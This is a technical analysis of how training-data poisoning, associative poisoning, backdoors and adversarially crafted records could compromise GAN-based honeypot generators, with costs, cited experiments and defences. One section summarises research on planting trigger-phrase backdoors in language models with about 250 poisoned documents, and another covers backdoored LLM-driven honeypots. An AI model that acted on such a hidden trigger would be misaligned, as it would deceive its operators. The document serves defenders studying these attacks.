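The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for the records it produces. If those records never come near a pattern the attacker has planted, the generator will not learn that pattern, even if the discriminator rates it as certainly real. Slight variants of common devices should therefore be easier to plant than bizarre ones, though this is an inference from how training works, not a measured result.

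GANs also lose variety. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes mode collapse, where a model keeps producing a few high-scoring samples instead of the full range of its training data. HoneyGAN Pots shows a milder form of this, with output that repeats itself far more than the real data do. A planted record that appears only once may therefore vanish from the output along with other rare records. But an attacker who plants many copies of one configuration makes it common, and a model that overproduces common configurations could generate it more often than ε predicts.

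Batch size matters too. With 186 planted records in the HoneyGAN Pots data and batches of 64, only about 3% of batches would contain any. If 10% of all the records were planted, the average batch would contain about six.

CTGAN, a conditional GAN for tables, compensates for rare classes through training by sampling, which draws rare categories more often than they occur in the data. A plain GAN handles such imbalance poorly, according to *Undermining Image and Text Classification Algorithms Using Adversarial Attacks* (2024). Rebalancing would help a honeypot builder who wants believable versions of uncommon devices, but it would also draw false records in those classes more often. If 186 false records made up a tenth of the smallest operating-system class in HoneyGAN Pots, drawing equally from all ten classes would raise those records' share of training draws from 0.05% to 1%.

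### How many machines that means

An attacker must add Nε/(1 − ε) false records to a set of N genuine ones for the false records to make up a share ε of the total. The table applies this formula to the class sizes that Gabrys and colleagues published.

| Operating system | Records in the data | False records for 10% of the class | False records for 25% of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTS | 1,674 | 186 | 558 |
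| Synology Router Manager | 3,616 | 402 | 1,206 |
| Debian | 5,391 | 599 | 1,797 |
| Windows Server | 104,584 | 11,621 | 34,862 |
| MikroTik RouterOS | 119,478 | 13,276 | 39,826 |
| All records | 378,973 | 42,109 | 126,325 |

Filling a tenth of the whole set takes about 42,100 false hosts, more than 200 times as many as filling a tenth of the QTS class. The roughly 17,900 false Ivanti hosts that appeared within a week in 2024 would have been enough to fill a tenth of any single class, but not a tenth of the whole set. These figures are calculated as if every record in the data were genuine, although internet scans already contain many honeypots.

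In the ideal case, a conditional GAN trained on the QTS class with 186 false records would produce about 100 attacker-shaped decoys in every 1,000 QTS decoys. An unconditional model trained on the same data would produce about one in every 2,000 decoys of all kinds. These figures are calculated from class sizes rather than measured in an experiment, and a real model could produce more or fewer attacker-shaped decoys.

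An attacker who looked for the planted pattern would recognise about a tenth of the QTS decoys and could still be fooled by the rest. But a deployment of only 20 QTS decoys would have an 88% chance of containing at least one recognisable decoy, and an intruder who found it could infer that the network probably has others.

### How different loss functions respond to outliers

The original GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a WGAN minimises the Wasserstein distance, as *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (2021) sets out. The two measures treat extreme records very differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however strange the planted records are. The Wasserstein distance has no such ceiling. It equals the largest gap in average score that any function f can open between two distributions, provided f changes no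 faster than the distance between records. For a poisoned training set, the honest part cancels:

$$W(p_r,p)=\sup_f\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p_r}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[f]\right\}=\sup_f\,\varepsilon\left\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[f]\right\}=\varepsilon\,W(p,q)$$

If the attacker can place the planted records arbitrarily far from the honest ones, W(p, q) has no upper limit, and even a tiny ε can produce a large shift. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2023) gives this as the reason for seeking a more robust version of the distance.

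*Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (2021) shows how much the choice of measure can matter when the model is simple. The task was to find the centre of a bell curve when 10% of the data came from a second, narrower curve. As the second curve moved further away, the error rose and then fell almost to zero with some measures, but kept growing with others. In theory, a GAN with a hinge loss belongs to the first group, and its error stays roughly proportional to the poisoning rate.

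This robustness doesn't carry over to a honeypot generator. A good measure fits a single bell curve to the larger of two clusters because the curve cannot represent both. A neural network can, so its best solution under either the Jensen–Shannon or the Wasserstein measure is the full mixture, including the planted records. The loss function affects how badly a few extreme records distort everything else, but it doesn't stop the model from learning a planted cluster.

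The encoding in HoneyGAN Pots also removes most of the danger from extreme records. Every grid holds exactly 64 ones, so two configurations with nothing in common differ in 128 cells, and the largest possible distance between records is √128, or about 11.3. At a poisoning rate of 10%, planted records can therefore shift the Wasserstein distance by at most 1.13. Plausible records that change only the service and product on one port differ from the originals in four cells, a distance of 2, so altering a tenth of the data this way would shift the Wasserstein distance by at most 0.2.

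Adding raw numbers, such as response times or session lengths, removes the limit on how far one machine can shift the average. A single reported delay of several hours could then move it a long way. Restricting every numeric field to a fixed range before training restores the limit with very little effort.

### Rates measured in experiments

The experiments on GANs use images or ordinary tables, not honeypot configurations, and they measure different kinds of success.

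Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, studied attackers who want a generator to behave normally except on one secret input. As a baseline, they added target samples to the training set and trained from scratch. The generator reproduced these samples reasonably well only when they made up at least 10% of the data, and at that level the attack was poorly hidden and training was unstable. The paper reports this result in a few lines, without a table. Its main experiments used a cartoon devil's face as the target among images of digits and everyday objects, which is a difficult pattern to plant. An attacker who plants slightly odd servers among ordinary ones might need less false data, and wouldn't need a secret input. The Monkey-Wrench Attack, which works through the discriminator, used similar rates of 10 to 20%.

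*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) comes closest to the problem of a small class. In federated training, many participants (here 50) train a shared model, each on their own data. The malicious participants relabelled every image of a source class as a similar target class, such as cats as dogs. The target class then follows the same mixture as above, with the poisoning rate β calculated within that class alone. Shah and Ghosh measured the divergence between the source class and the images the model generated for the target label. If the divergence falls, the generated "dogs" have become more like cats.

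| Share of the target class that is false | Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | +0.9% | +0.5% | +0.9% |
| 17% | +1.1% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 23% | −12.7% | −10.8% | −12.1% |
| 33% | −29.5% | −24.9% | −28.3% |
| 50% | −35.9% | −33.1% | −35.1% |

The figures are changes from the clean model, calculated from the paper's results. The output does not shift towards the source class at 9% or 17% false data, but clearly does at 23%. This looks like a threshold, although the paper's theory predicts a steady decline from the start. The measure may be too coarse to register a few false samples. Results for the three datasets also rise and fall almost together, even in their irregularities. This is odd for separate experiments on such different images, so it is safer to treat them as one result than as three.

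In a stronger version of the attack, malicious participants gave the false samples five times the normal weight. Shah and Ghosh also tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). At the highest rate, where false samples made up 83% of the target class by effective weight, the overall FID on FEMNIST rose only from 28.4 to 30.1, while the target class's FID rose from 31.7 to 89.4. They conclude that a defender has to check each class separately.

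The best evidence for tables, which are closer to honeypot configurations, comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*. They flipped the labels of 10%, 30% or 50% of the records in three datasets, including census and loan data, and trained CTGAN and two other kinds of generator on the altered data. They then trained classifiers on the generated data and tested them on real data. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 1% to 5%, depending on the classifier. It fell by 2% to 9% at 30% and by 41% to 44% at 50%. The large drop at 50% is expected, because a yes-or-no label that is wrong half the time carries no information.

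The Wasserstein distance between generated and real data rose by 388% at a poisoning rate of 10%, but by only 295% at 50%. Checking this distance may therefore reveal poisoning early without showing how bad it is. The check can also raise false alarms, since stopping training too soon increased the distance by about 100% with no poisoning. It also needs clean data for comparison, which a builder who relies on scans lacks without a trusted reference set. The published figures are averages over all three generators, so they don't show how CTGAN did by itself.

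*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes a subtler attack that changes how features occur together without changing how often each one appears.

None of these experiments measured how many generated machines match a planted configuration, which is what a honeypot builder most needs to know. Builders can measure this themselves by adding a harmless marker configuration to one class at 1%, 5% and 10%, retraining each time, and counting how often the marker appears in the output. The test should be practical because HoneyGAN Pots is a small model with short training runs, and builders would learn more about their own system from it than from any of the published rates.

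### The 250-document result for language models

Research on language models seems to suggest that far smaller shares of poisoned data are enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

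The figures of 250 documents and 186 false QTS devices are not directly comparable, because the language model changed its behaviour only when the trigger appeared in the prompt. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model a different response to it. A honeypot generator receives random noise and perhaps a class label, and people who visit its decoys supply neither. A planted configuration therefore has to appear among the genuine ones in the generator's ordinary output, so its share of the training data matters.

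GANs are also trained differently from language models. A language model trains directly on every document, and its loss rises whenever it gives the next word a low probability. A GAN's generator has no such loss for each record, so it can leave out a rare pattern with little increase in its overall loss.

Other image generators can also learn triggered behaviour from small shares of poisoned data. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested models that build images by gradually removing noise. Poisoning 1% of the data made the trigger work 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, and poisoning 5% raised the range to 74% to 100%. These figures also apply only when someone supplies the trigger, so they don't predict how often a planted machine would appear among ordinary decoys.

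Part of the language-model result may still apply to a conditional GAN, because the class label acts partly as a trigger by selecting which part of the data the model imitates. In the ideal case, a builder can't dilute an attack on a rare class by collecting more data about common ones. For example, adding a million MikroTik routers to the training set would not change the number of false records needed to fill a tenth of the QTS class.

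### Training that tolerates some false data

Several methods try to make the generator ignore part of its training set. The crudest is trimming: the builder removes a fixed share of records that look least like the rest, then trains on what remains. Partial optimal transport builds the same idea into the loss. The ordinary Wasserstein distance has to account for every record, whereas the partial version can leave a share ε unmatched. Nietert and colleagues showed that this requires only one extra term in the WGAN objective:

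$$W^{\varepsilon}(p_r,p_g)=\sup_f\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p_r}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[f]-2\varepsilon\,\|f\|_\infty\right\}$$

Here f is the discriminator, with the same limit on its slope as before, and ‖f‖∞ is the largest absolute score it gives. The penalty discourages the discriminator from giving extreme scores to a handful of odd records. In tests on contaminated image data, the method did better than two earlier robust WGANs.

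*Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi, 2020) describes one of those earlier methods. It trains a third network alongside the usual two to weight each training record, giving low weights to records that are hard for the generator to produce. A setting called ρ limits how unequal the weights can be. On CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with handwritten digits, the method improved the FID from 37.5 to 29.9 at the best setting, and the generator stopped producing digits. The method made little difference on clean data, where the FID rose from 28.5 to 29.5 in the worst case and improved slightly in two others. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) reports a similar result on artificial data, where outliers badly affected an ordinary WGAN but a robust version followed the clean data.

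The extra computation is moderate, since Balaji and colleagues' method needs one more network and Nietert and colleagues' needs only the extra term. Choosing the settings is harder. Balaji and colleagues suggest using performance on a validation set or, if the share of outliers γ is known, setting ρ = γ/(2(1 − γ)). A builder facing an attacker doesn't know γ, and a validation set taken from the same scan will also contain planted records.

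The greater risk is that the method discards the wrong records. It treats records that are hard to generate as suspect, and these include rare real devices as well as false ones. With a setting that allows for 5% outliers, the model can ignore 18,949 of the HoneyGAN Pots records, which is 11 times the size of the QTS class. It could drop every QTS, Synology Router Manager and Debian machine and still discard 8,268 other records. The tests on clean images don't rule this out, because all the classes in CIFAR-10 are the same size.

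A careful attacker can avoid submitting outliers. Robust training would tend to keep many copies of a plausible configuration because they are easy to generate. It works best against extreme values and random junk, and the grid encoding already limits the effect of both.

A builder can reduce the danger to rare devices by applying the allowance within each class. For the QTS class, 5% is 84 records, so the class as a whole remains in the dataset. Caps on how much any one network can contribute also work better within each class, because a cap on the whole dataset hardly restricts someone who needs only 186 records. A cap of 17 QTS records per network, about 1% of the class, would force that attacker to use machines on at least 11 networks. A cap this strict would also discard some genuine devices, so the builder should count how many records it removes before adopting it.

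These class-level measures follow from the arithmetic, but no published study has tested them on honeypot data. They also do little in a class where most records are already false, such as the ProConOS controllers in the Censys data, because they assume that most records are genuine. There, the builder needs data from verified machines, and a few dozen such machines would help more than any adjustment to the loss function.

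## Poisoning that ordinary quality checks do not show

Crude poisoning usually disturbs statistics that builders already check. When Liu and colleagues suppressed all but the most informative tenth of the features in their training tables, the Wasserstein distance between generated and real data rose by more than 2,900%. A careful attacker can avoid such an obvious sign. With influence over the training data, they can change which features appear together while keeping each feature as common as before. If they control the training itself, they can supply a finished generator that behaves normally until it receives a secret input.

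### Changing which features occur together

Mohus, Li and Yang call the manipulation of pairings associative poisoning, and set it out in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, such as whether a machine has port 21 open and whether it has port 161 open. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of records with neither feature, B only, A only and both. The attacker changes these shares by an amount δ (a different quantity from the poisoning rate ε):

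$$P_{\text{neither}}=a+\delta,\qquad P_{B\text{ only}}=b-\delta,\qquad P_{A\text{ only}}=c-\delta,\qquad P_{\text{both}}=d+\delta$$

The share of machines with A stays at c + d because the two changes cancel, and the share with B is unchanged for the same reason. A positive δ makes the features occur together more often, and a negative δ less often. The attacker has to alter a share 2|δ| of the records.

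Suppose 20% of the 10,000 machines in a dataset have A and 10% have B, independently of each other. The attacker adds B to 300 machines that had only A and removes B from 300 that had only B.

| Records with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 200 | 500 |
| A only | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| B only | 800 | 500 |
| Neither | 7,200 | 7,500 |
| A in total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

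B now appears on 25% of the machines with A, up from 10%. For features that start out independent, with frequencies u and v, the correlation after the attack is

$$r=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}=\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{0.2\times0.8\times0.1\times0.9}}=0.25$$

A report listing how often each port is open would be identical before and after.

The example assumes that the attacker can alter records, but someone who poisons an internet scan by putting up new machines can only add them. Raising the joint frequency to 5% while keeping A at 20% and B at 10% would then take 6,000 new machines, most of them with neither feature, compared with 600 altered records. The attacker could instead add 316 machines that have both features. This also brings the joint frequency to 5%, but it raises A to 22.5% and B to 12.8%. A builder who has never seen the clean data probably wouldn't notice shifts of that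 size.

### How the pairing gives decoys away

If the generator learns the new pairing, 5% of its decoys will have both features, compared with 2% of real machines. An intruder who knows about the pairing can look for machines with both. On a network where one machine in ten is a decoy, a machine with both features has a 22% chance of being a decoy, which is only somewhat better than the 10% chance for a machine picked at random.

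The attacker can do better by choosing features that rarely occur together. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 honest records have both. The same 600 alterations would raise that number to 310, making the combination 31 times as common among decoys as among real machines. On the same network, a machine with both features would then have about a 78% chance of being a decoy. But only 3% of the decoys would have the combination, so the intruder still could not recognise the other 97%. The attacker could expose more decoys by planting several pairings, but would have to alter more records.

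### What the experiments found

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on a GAN, Diffusion StyleGAN, and on a diffusion model, DDPM-IP, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The training images were celebrity faces from CelebA and food photographs from Recipe1M. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data, and each generator took four to eight days to train. They then used classifiers to detect which features appeared in the generated images.

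| Feature pair | Generator | Mean correlation, clean | Mean correlation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

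All six changes are statistically significant, although the one for olive oil and eggs is tiny. The results for DDPM-IP on Recipe1M are missing because training was unstable.

The 12 comparisons of feature frequencies also found no significant difference between clean and poisoned generators. This is fairly weak evidence that the attack left those frequencies unchanged, because they varied so much from one generator to another. High cheekbones appear in about 45% of the training images, but their frequency ranged from 6% to 51% across the ten clean and ten poisoned generators in one comparison. With so much variation and so few generators, only a large shift would have been detectable.

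The evidence on image quality is mixed too. Mohus and colleagues describe the FID scores of clean and poisoned generators as nearly identical, yet in their own tests the difference was significant in three of the six comparisons, all with Diffusion StyleGAN. The poisoned generators scored worse in two of these and better in the third, so a builder couldn't rely on FID to detect poisoning. The researchers also scored each generator against its own training set, so a poisoned generator scored well by reproducing poisoned data.

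For the pair of high cheekbones and male, the largest attack replaced 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%. The replacements were to come from a held-out part of the dataset with only about 40,500 images, so either many of them appeared more than once or the actual attack was smaller. At full strength, the attack would produce a correlation of about 0.94 between the two attributes in the training data, but the correlation in the generated faces reached only 0.44. Mohus and colleagues attribute this kind of shortfall to imperfect training and classifier errors.

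Smaller attacks can also work. In a separate test with the open-mouth and lipstick pair, the attacker controlled between 5% and 30% of the data. The effect was significant from 10% upwards but not at 5%, which is similar to the rates for other attacks on GANs. The honeypot example alters 6% of the records, so a real generator might learn only part of the correlation of 0.25.

Numeric features proved harder to manipulate. Only one of six attempts to change the relationship between average colours in Diffusion StyleGAN's output had a significant effect. On DDPM-IP, an attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue weakened it instead. This attack may therefore pose less risk to numeric fields in a honeypot's training data, such as response times or session lengths, than to yes-or-no fields.

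### Checking every pair

Mohus and colleagues sort poisoning attacks into levels according to what a simple detector would have to know about the clean data:

- **Level 0** attacks change the number of records, so the detector needs only the correct total.
- **Level 1** attacks change how often a single feature appears, so the detector needs one frequency for each feature.
- **Level 2** attacks, which include associative poisoning, preserve those frequencies and change a pair. The detector needs a joint frequency for every pair of features.

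They conclude that a level 2 detector is impractical because the work it requires grows too quickly with the number of features. That may be true for images, where an attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled, but it isn't true for the configurations in HoneyGAN Pots.

The 64-by-32 grid has 2,048 cells, which form 2,096,128 pairs. About 30,000 of these cannot occur, because each port's column holds exactly one service and one product. Every record contains 64 ones and therefore 2,016 pairs, so counting the pairs in all 378,973 records takes about 764 million additions. An ordinary laptop can do this in minutes at most, and the table takes up less than 10 megabytes. Counting triples, which an attacker might use to evade a check on pairs, would take only about 16 billion additions.

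Interpreting the counts is much harder because real machines have many strong associations. Remote desktop on port 3389 usually indicates Windows, for example. A planted correlation of 0.25 would be weaker than many genuine ones, so a honeypot builder needs a trusted reference set to tell which associations are normal. Mohus and colleagues consider a guaranteed clean dataset unrealistic, but the builder can at least verify some machines directly.

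The size of that set limits what the builder can find. Suppose the scan puts A and B together on 5% of machines, and the true figure is 2%. In a random sample of 680 verified machines, the builder would expect 34 with both features and find about 14. If the scan were accurate, a shortfall that large would occur by chance about once in 15,000 comparisons. This would be strong evidence if the builder had suspected that pair beforehand, but a search through two million pairs could produce more than 100 equally large shortfalls without any attack. At the usual 5% significance level, the search could produce about 100,000 false alarms.

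The builder can either verify more machines or test fewer pairs. Around 2,000 verified machines would usually be enough to make this pair stand out even in a search of the whole grid. Checking only which of the 30 ports are open together leaves 435 pairs, few enough that such a shortfall would rarely appear by chance. This narrower check would miss a pairing between particular products. Both calculations assume that the verified machines are a random sample of the population in the scan, which a company's own inventory is not.

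For each unusual pair, the builder can check the original scan records to see where the machines are. If most of the machines with that pair appeared in the same week or belong to one hosting provider, they are worth investigating further.

Mohus and colleagues propose a defence but have not tested it. It measures the association between every pair of labelled features, flags the most extreme pairs and alters the data to make the features in those pairs independent. In honeypot data, this alteration could do more harm than the attack, so removing suspicious records is safer. For instance, breaking the link between Windows and remote desktop would put Windows services on Linux decoys and make them easy to recognise.

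### Generators with a hidden trigger

A builder who downloads a finished generator, or pays someone else to train one, faces a different risk, which is that the supplier may have added a backdoor. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) presented the first backdoor attacks on GANs. The trigger was a noise input whose last value was set to −100. Ordinary noise comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so it would effectively never contain that value.

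To teach the generator its hidden behaviour, they trained it against two discriminators. One compared its ordinary output with the genuine data. The other, D_bd, compared its output on triggered noise with whatever the attacker wanted it to produce. The generator tried to maximise the average of the two results:

$$L_G=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D(G(z))\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))\right]$$

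Here z is ordinary noise and z_bd is noise containing the trigger. The backdoor barely affected ordinary output. The FID was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's on handwritten digits and slightly better on photographs and faces. In another test, a generator of everyday photographs produced handwritten digits when given the trigger. The attacker needs the training data and full control of training. Salem and colleagues proposed no defences.

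Rawat and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can do the same to a generator that someone else has already trained. Their attacks minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{stealth}}+\lambda\,\left\|G^{*}(z_{\text{trigger}})-x_{\text{target}}\right\|^2$$

The first part, the stealth term, keeps the altered generator G*'s output normal for inputs without the trigger. The second part makes G* produce a chosen target when it receives the trigger, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the attacker starts with a finished generator G, the stealth term can be the average squared difference between G*(z) and G(z) on ordinary noise, so the attacker doesn't need the original training data.

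| Attack | What the attacker needs | How it works | Which inspection can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAAN | Training data and control of training | A second discriminator teaches the hidden output | Searching for noise that produces a suspected target |
| TrAIL | Training data and control of training | The loss includes the hidden output from the start | The same search |
| ReD | A finished generator | The generator learns to copy its old behaviour except on the trigger | The same search |
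| ReX | A finished generator | Extra units are trained alongside the original ones, which stay fixed | Examining the weights, at least in small models |

In one test, Rawat and colleagues used StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces that takes more than 41 days to train on one graphics processor. They needed less than a day on the same kind of processor to make it produce a stop sign when triggered. The images it produced without the trigger changed by an average of just over 2% per pixel.

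### Inspecting a generator from outside

Generating many samples and looking for strange ones, the obvious check, can miss a backdoor. Rawat and colleagues drew a million samples from each of their smaller backdoored generators, and in most cases the sample closest to the hidden target was no closer than the closest one from a clean generator. They illustrate why with a backdoor that produces the hidden output whenever all 128 noise values are positive. Each value is positive half the time, so a random sample has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of revealing the backdoor, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

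A more efficient check starts from a suspected target and uses the generator's gradients to find noise that produces it. This check exposed every attack on the small GANs except ReX. But it works only if the defender can guess the target, and a slightly unusual server is much harder to guess than a devil's face among handwritten digits. ReX left large blocks of zeros in the small models' weights, which a defender could see by examining them, but the weights it altered in StyleGAN looked normal.

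The defender needs the model's weights for any of this. A supplier that offers only an online service can run a separate program to answer triggered requests, and no practical amount of sampling will reveal it.

Rawat and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors without finding them first. Switching off half the units in one layer destroyed the hidden output of TrAIL, ReD and ReX with little effect on ordinary digits, but it did not remove BAAAN's backdoor. Training a new generator to imitate the suspect one on ordinary noise removed all four backdoors. This takes more computation, and the new generator copies any flaw in the suspect one's ordinary output, including a planted pairing.

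Few researchers have continued this work on GANs. Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, add a third network that puts subtle triggers into a GAN's training images, but they start from a single image, so their results are limited evidence about realistic datasets. Most later research concerns diffusion models. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, notes that defences built for classifiers cannot be applied directly to diffusion models, and that only a few defences exist for these models.

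*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where an attacker uploads a compromised diffusion model to a public repository and a company downloads it. Diffusion models predict noise at every step, and a backdoor makes successive predictions differ more than usual. An auditor with 500 clean examples can detect this from logs, without the model's weights. The method raised average detection accuracy by 11% over earlier defences, and the accompanying repair disabled 98.5% of triggered samples. The method does not work on an ordinary GAN, which generates each sample in a single step and so has no successive predictions to compare.

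### When a backdoor matters for a honeypot

A builder who trains a small GAN in house, as Gabrys and colleagues did, can largely ignore these attacks, because no outside supplier handles the model and visitors to the decoys don't supply its input noise. In-house training is the simplest defence. Rawat and colleagues assume that the victim lacks the resources to train a model, which is reasonable for StyleGAN but not for a network that processes small black-and-white grids.

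An attacker who has poisoned a downloaded GAN still needs a way to deliver the trigger. An insider could do it, as could someone who knows the seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random values. Rawat and colleagues warn that a supplier could publish sample code with a fixed seed and choose a trigger that the code will generate. A builder should therefore replace the supplier's seed with a secret one. A secret seed matters even if the model is clean, because anyone with the same model and seed can generate the same list of decoys in advance.

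A dishonest supplier could make decoys recognisable without a trigger, either by putting a recognisable pairing into every decoy or by keeping a copy of the generator and learning its most common configurations. The repetition in HoneyGAN Pots suggests that the second method could be quite effective. Inspections for hidden triggers would find neither problem.

Liu and colleagues point out that a provider of outsourced data can cut corners as well as tamper with the data, and that the recipient often has no real data for comparison. When they replaced a proper generator with a much simpler statistical model, accuracy fell by only about 2% for one classifier and 1% for another, and the Wasserstein distance rose by about 7%. A client would have trouble noticing these changes, but can limit the risk by keeping some verified records that the provider never sees and comparing the delivered decoys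 with them.

Triggers matter most for honeypots built on large language models, such as *HoneyGPT* (2024), which simulates a computer terminal, because few builders can train such a model themselves and the visitor's commands become part of its input. If the model has a backdoor that responds to a particular phrase, a visitor who knows the phrase can type it and see whether the terminal gives an answer no real machine would give.

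## Data built to fool the discriminator

A planted record affects a GAN through the discriminator's score. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker hopes that enough copies will earn a high score. An attacker with a similar discriminator can instead test each record on it and adjust the record until it gets the desired score. In the one detailed experiment on GAN training, records adjusted this way did only slightly more damage than ordinary bad data. The risk is greater for a builder who reuses the discriminator to filter incoming data, because it may accept even unadjusted false records.

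### How a wrong score misdirects the generator

Each training step changes the generator's weights, θ, to raise the average score of its output. In a WGAN, the direction of that change is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D(G_\theta(z))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[J_\theta(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x D(x)\big|_{x=G_\theta(z)}\right]$$

J_θ(z) describes how each part of a generated record changes with each weight. ∇ₓD is the change to the record that would raise the discriminator's score fastest.

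If the discriminator scores a malformed record too high, nearby records also score higher the closer they are to it, and the generator's output moves towards it. The generator is drawn less strongly to a genuine record that the discriminator scores too low, so it learns that kind of machine less well.

A discriminator can be fooled without an attacker. In *On the Anomalous Generalization of GANs*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that a discriminator can accept pixel-by-pixel combinations of real images as real, even when the result looks nothing like the training data. The generator then learns to produce such combinations.

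Projected gradient descent (PGD) lets an attacker find such mistakes deliberately. Training adjusts a network's weights to suit the data, whereas PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(D(x_k),t)\right)\right)$$

Here t is the score the attacker wants, 1 for real or 0 for fake, and L measures how far the current score is from it. Each step changes every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that reduces L. The projection Π_ε then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. (In this formula, ε is not a poisoning rate.) With a small ε, the image can look almost unchanged and still receive a very different score.

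### The Monkey-Wrench Attack

In *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, Rudavskyy and Miri (2022) used PGD to sabotage GAN training. One version of their Monkey-Wrench Attack starts with malformed images from a GAN trained for only one or two passes through the data. PGD then alters these images so that a discriminator scores them as real, which is meant to lead the victim's generator to produce similarly poor output. The other version starts with genuine images and alters them so that the discriminator scores them as fake. The paper calls both kinds of planted image "decoys", but they are unrelated to honeypots.

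The attacker doesn't need the victim's trained weights. Rudavskyy and Miri assumed the attacker knows the network design and training settings, and ran PGD on a discriminator from a separate GAN trained in a similar way.

The experiments covered four types of GAN: a conditional GAN (CGAN), a variant that also predicts each image's class (AC-GAN), a WGAN and a WGAN-GP. The training images were handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and planted images made up 10% or 20% of the data. Combined with two versions of the attack, these choices gave 32 settings, with 50 GANs trained for each.

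The researchers counted a setting as a success only if the results ruled out two null hypotheses: that the attack had no effect, and that any bad data would do as much harm. They checked the first against GANs trained on clean data and the second against GANs trained on malformed images without PGD. The middle half of the setting's 50 FID scores could not overlap with the middle half of either comparison group's scores. They chose this criterion, which is stricter than the usual test of significance, because smaller differences weren't visible in the generated images.

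| GAN type | Successes on MNIST (of 4) | Successes on Fashion-MNIST (of 4) | Successes left after simulated filtering (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AC-GAN | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| WGAN | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WGAN-GP | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The attack succeeded in 13 of the 32 settings, including all eight on WGAN-GP, the type that HoneyGAN Pots uses. Rudavskyy and Miri suggest that more complex loss functions are more vulnerable, but four GAN types are too few to separate the effect of the loss from the effects of other differences between them. The original GAN loss gives little weight to a record that already scores close to 1, while the Wasserstein loss weights all records equally. This may be part of the reason, but at most part, because the plain WGAN also weights records equally and the attack failed in seven of its eight settings.

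The experiment also does not establish whether fooling the discriminator caused the damage. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and ε was 1.0, so PGD could move each pixel by half its full range, enough to turn mid-grey into black. The comparison images had no added noise, so the experiment did not test whether random noise of the same strength would have done similar harm.

### Filtering out the planted images

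As a defence, Rudavskyy and Miri used Defense-GAN, which relies on a generator trained on clean data. For each incoming image, Defense-GAN searches for the noise input that makes the generator reproduce the image most closely. If even the best match is poor, the image is suspect. They considered losing 20% to 30% of the dataset acceptable. At that rate, HoneyGAN Pots would lose between 76,000 and 114,000 records, probably including a disproportionate share of rare devices, as with robust training.

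Only three settings still succeeded after filtering, all with WGAN-GP on Fashion-MNIST. With 20% planted images, the median FID was 119 for GANs trained on ordinary malformed images, 130 for those trained on malformed images with PGD, and 124 for those trained on altered genuine images. PGD therefore made the result at most 9% worse than ordinary malformed images did. With 10% planted images, only the malformed images with PGD succeeded, and the result was 3.5% worse than with ordinary malformed images.

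Rudavskyy and Miri estimated these figures because retraining all the GANs on filtered data would have taken too much computation. They assumed that FID rises linearly with the number of planted images and calculated what it would be with fewer. They also used the same GAN to craft and detect the images, which they acknowledge may have made detection look better than it would be in practice.

They conclude that such attacks are "challenging to execute in practice", probably because GANs tolerate some noise in their data. They are still concerned because the attack did best against the most advanced GAN and, after filtering, on the more complex dataset, which is closer to real use. They also think an operator could mistake the malformed images for a technical fault and take no security measures.

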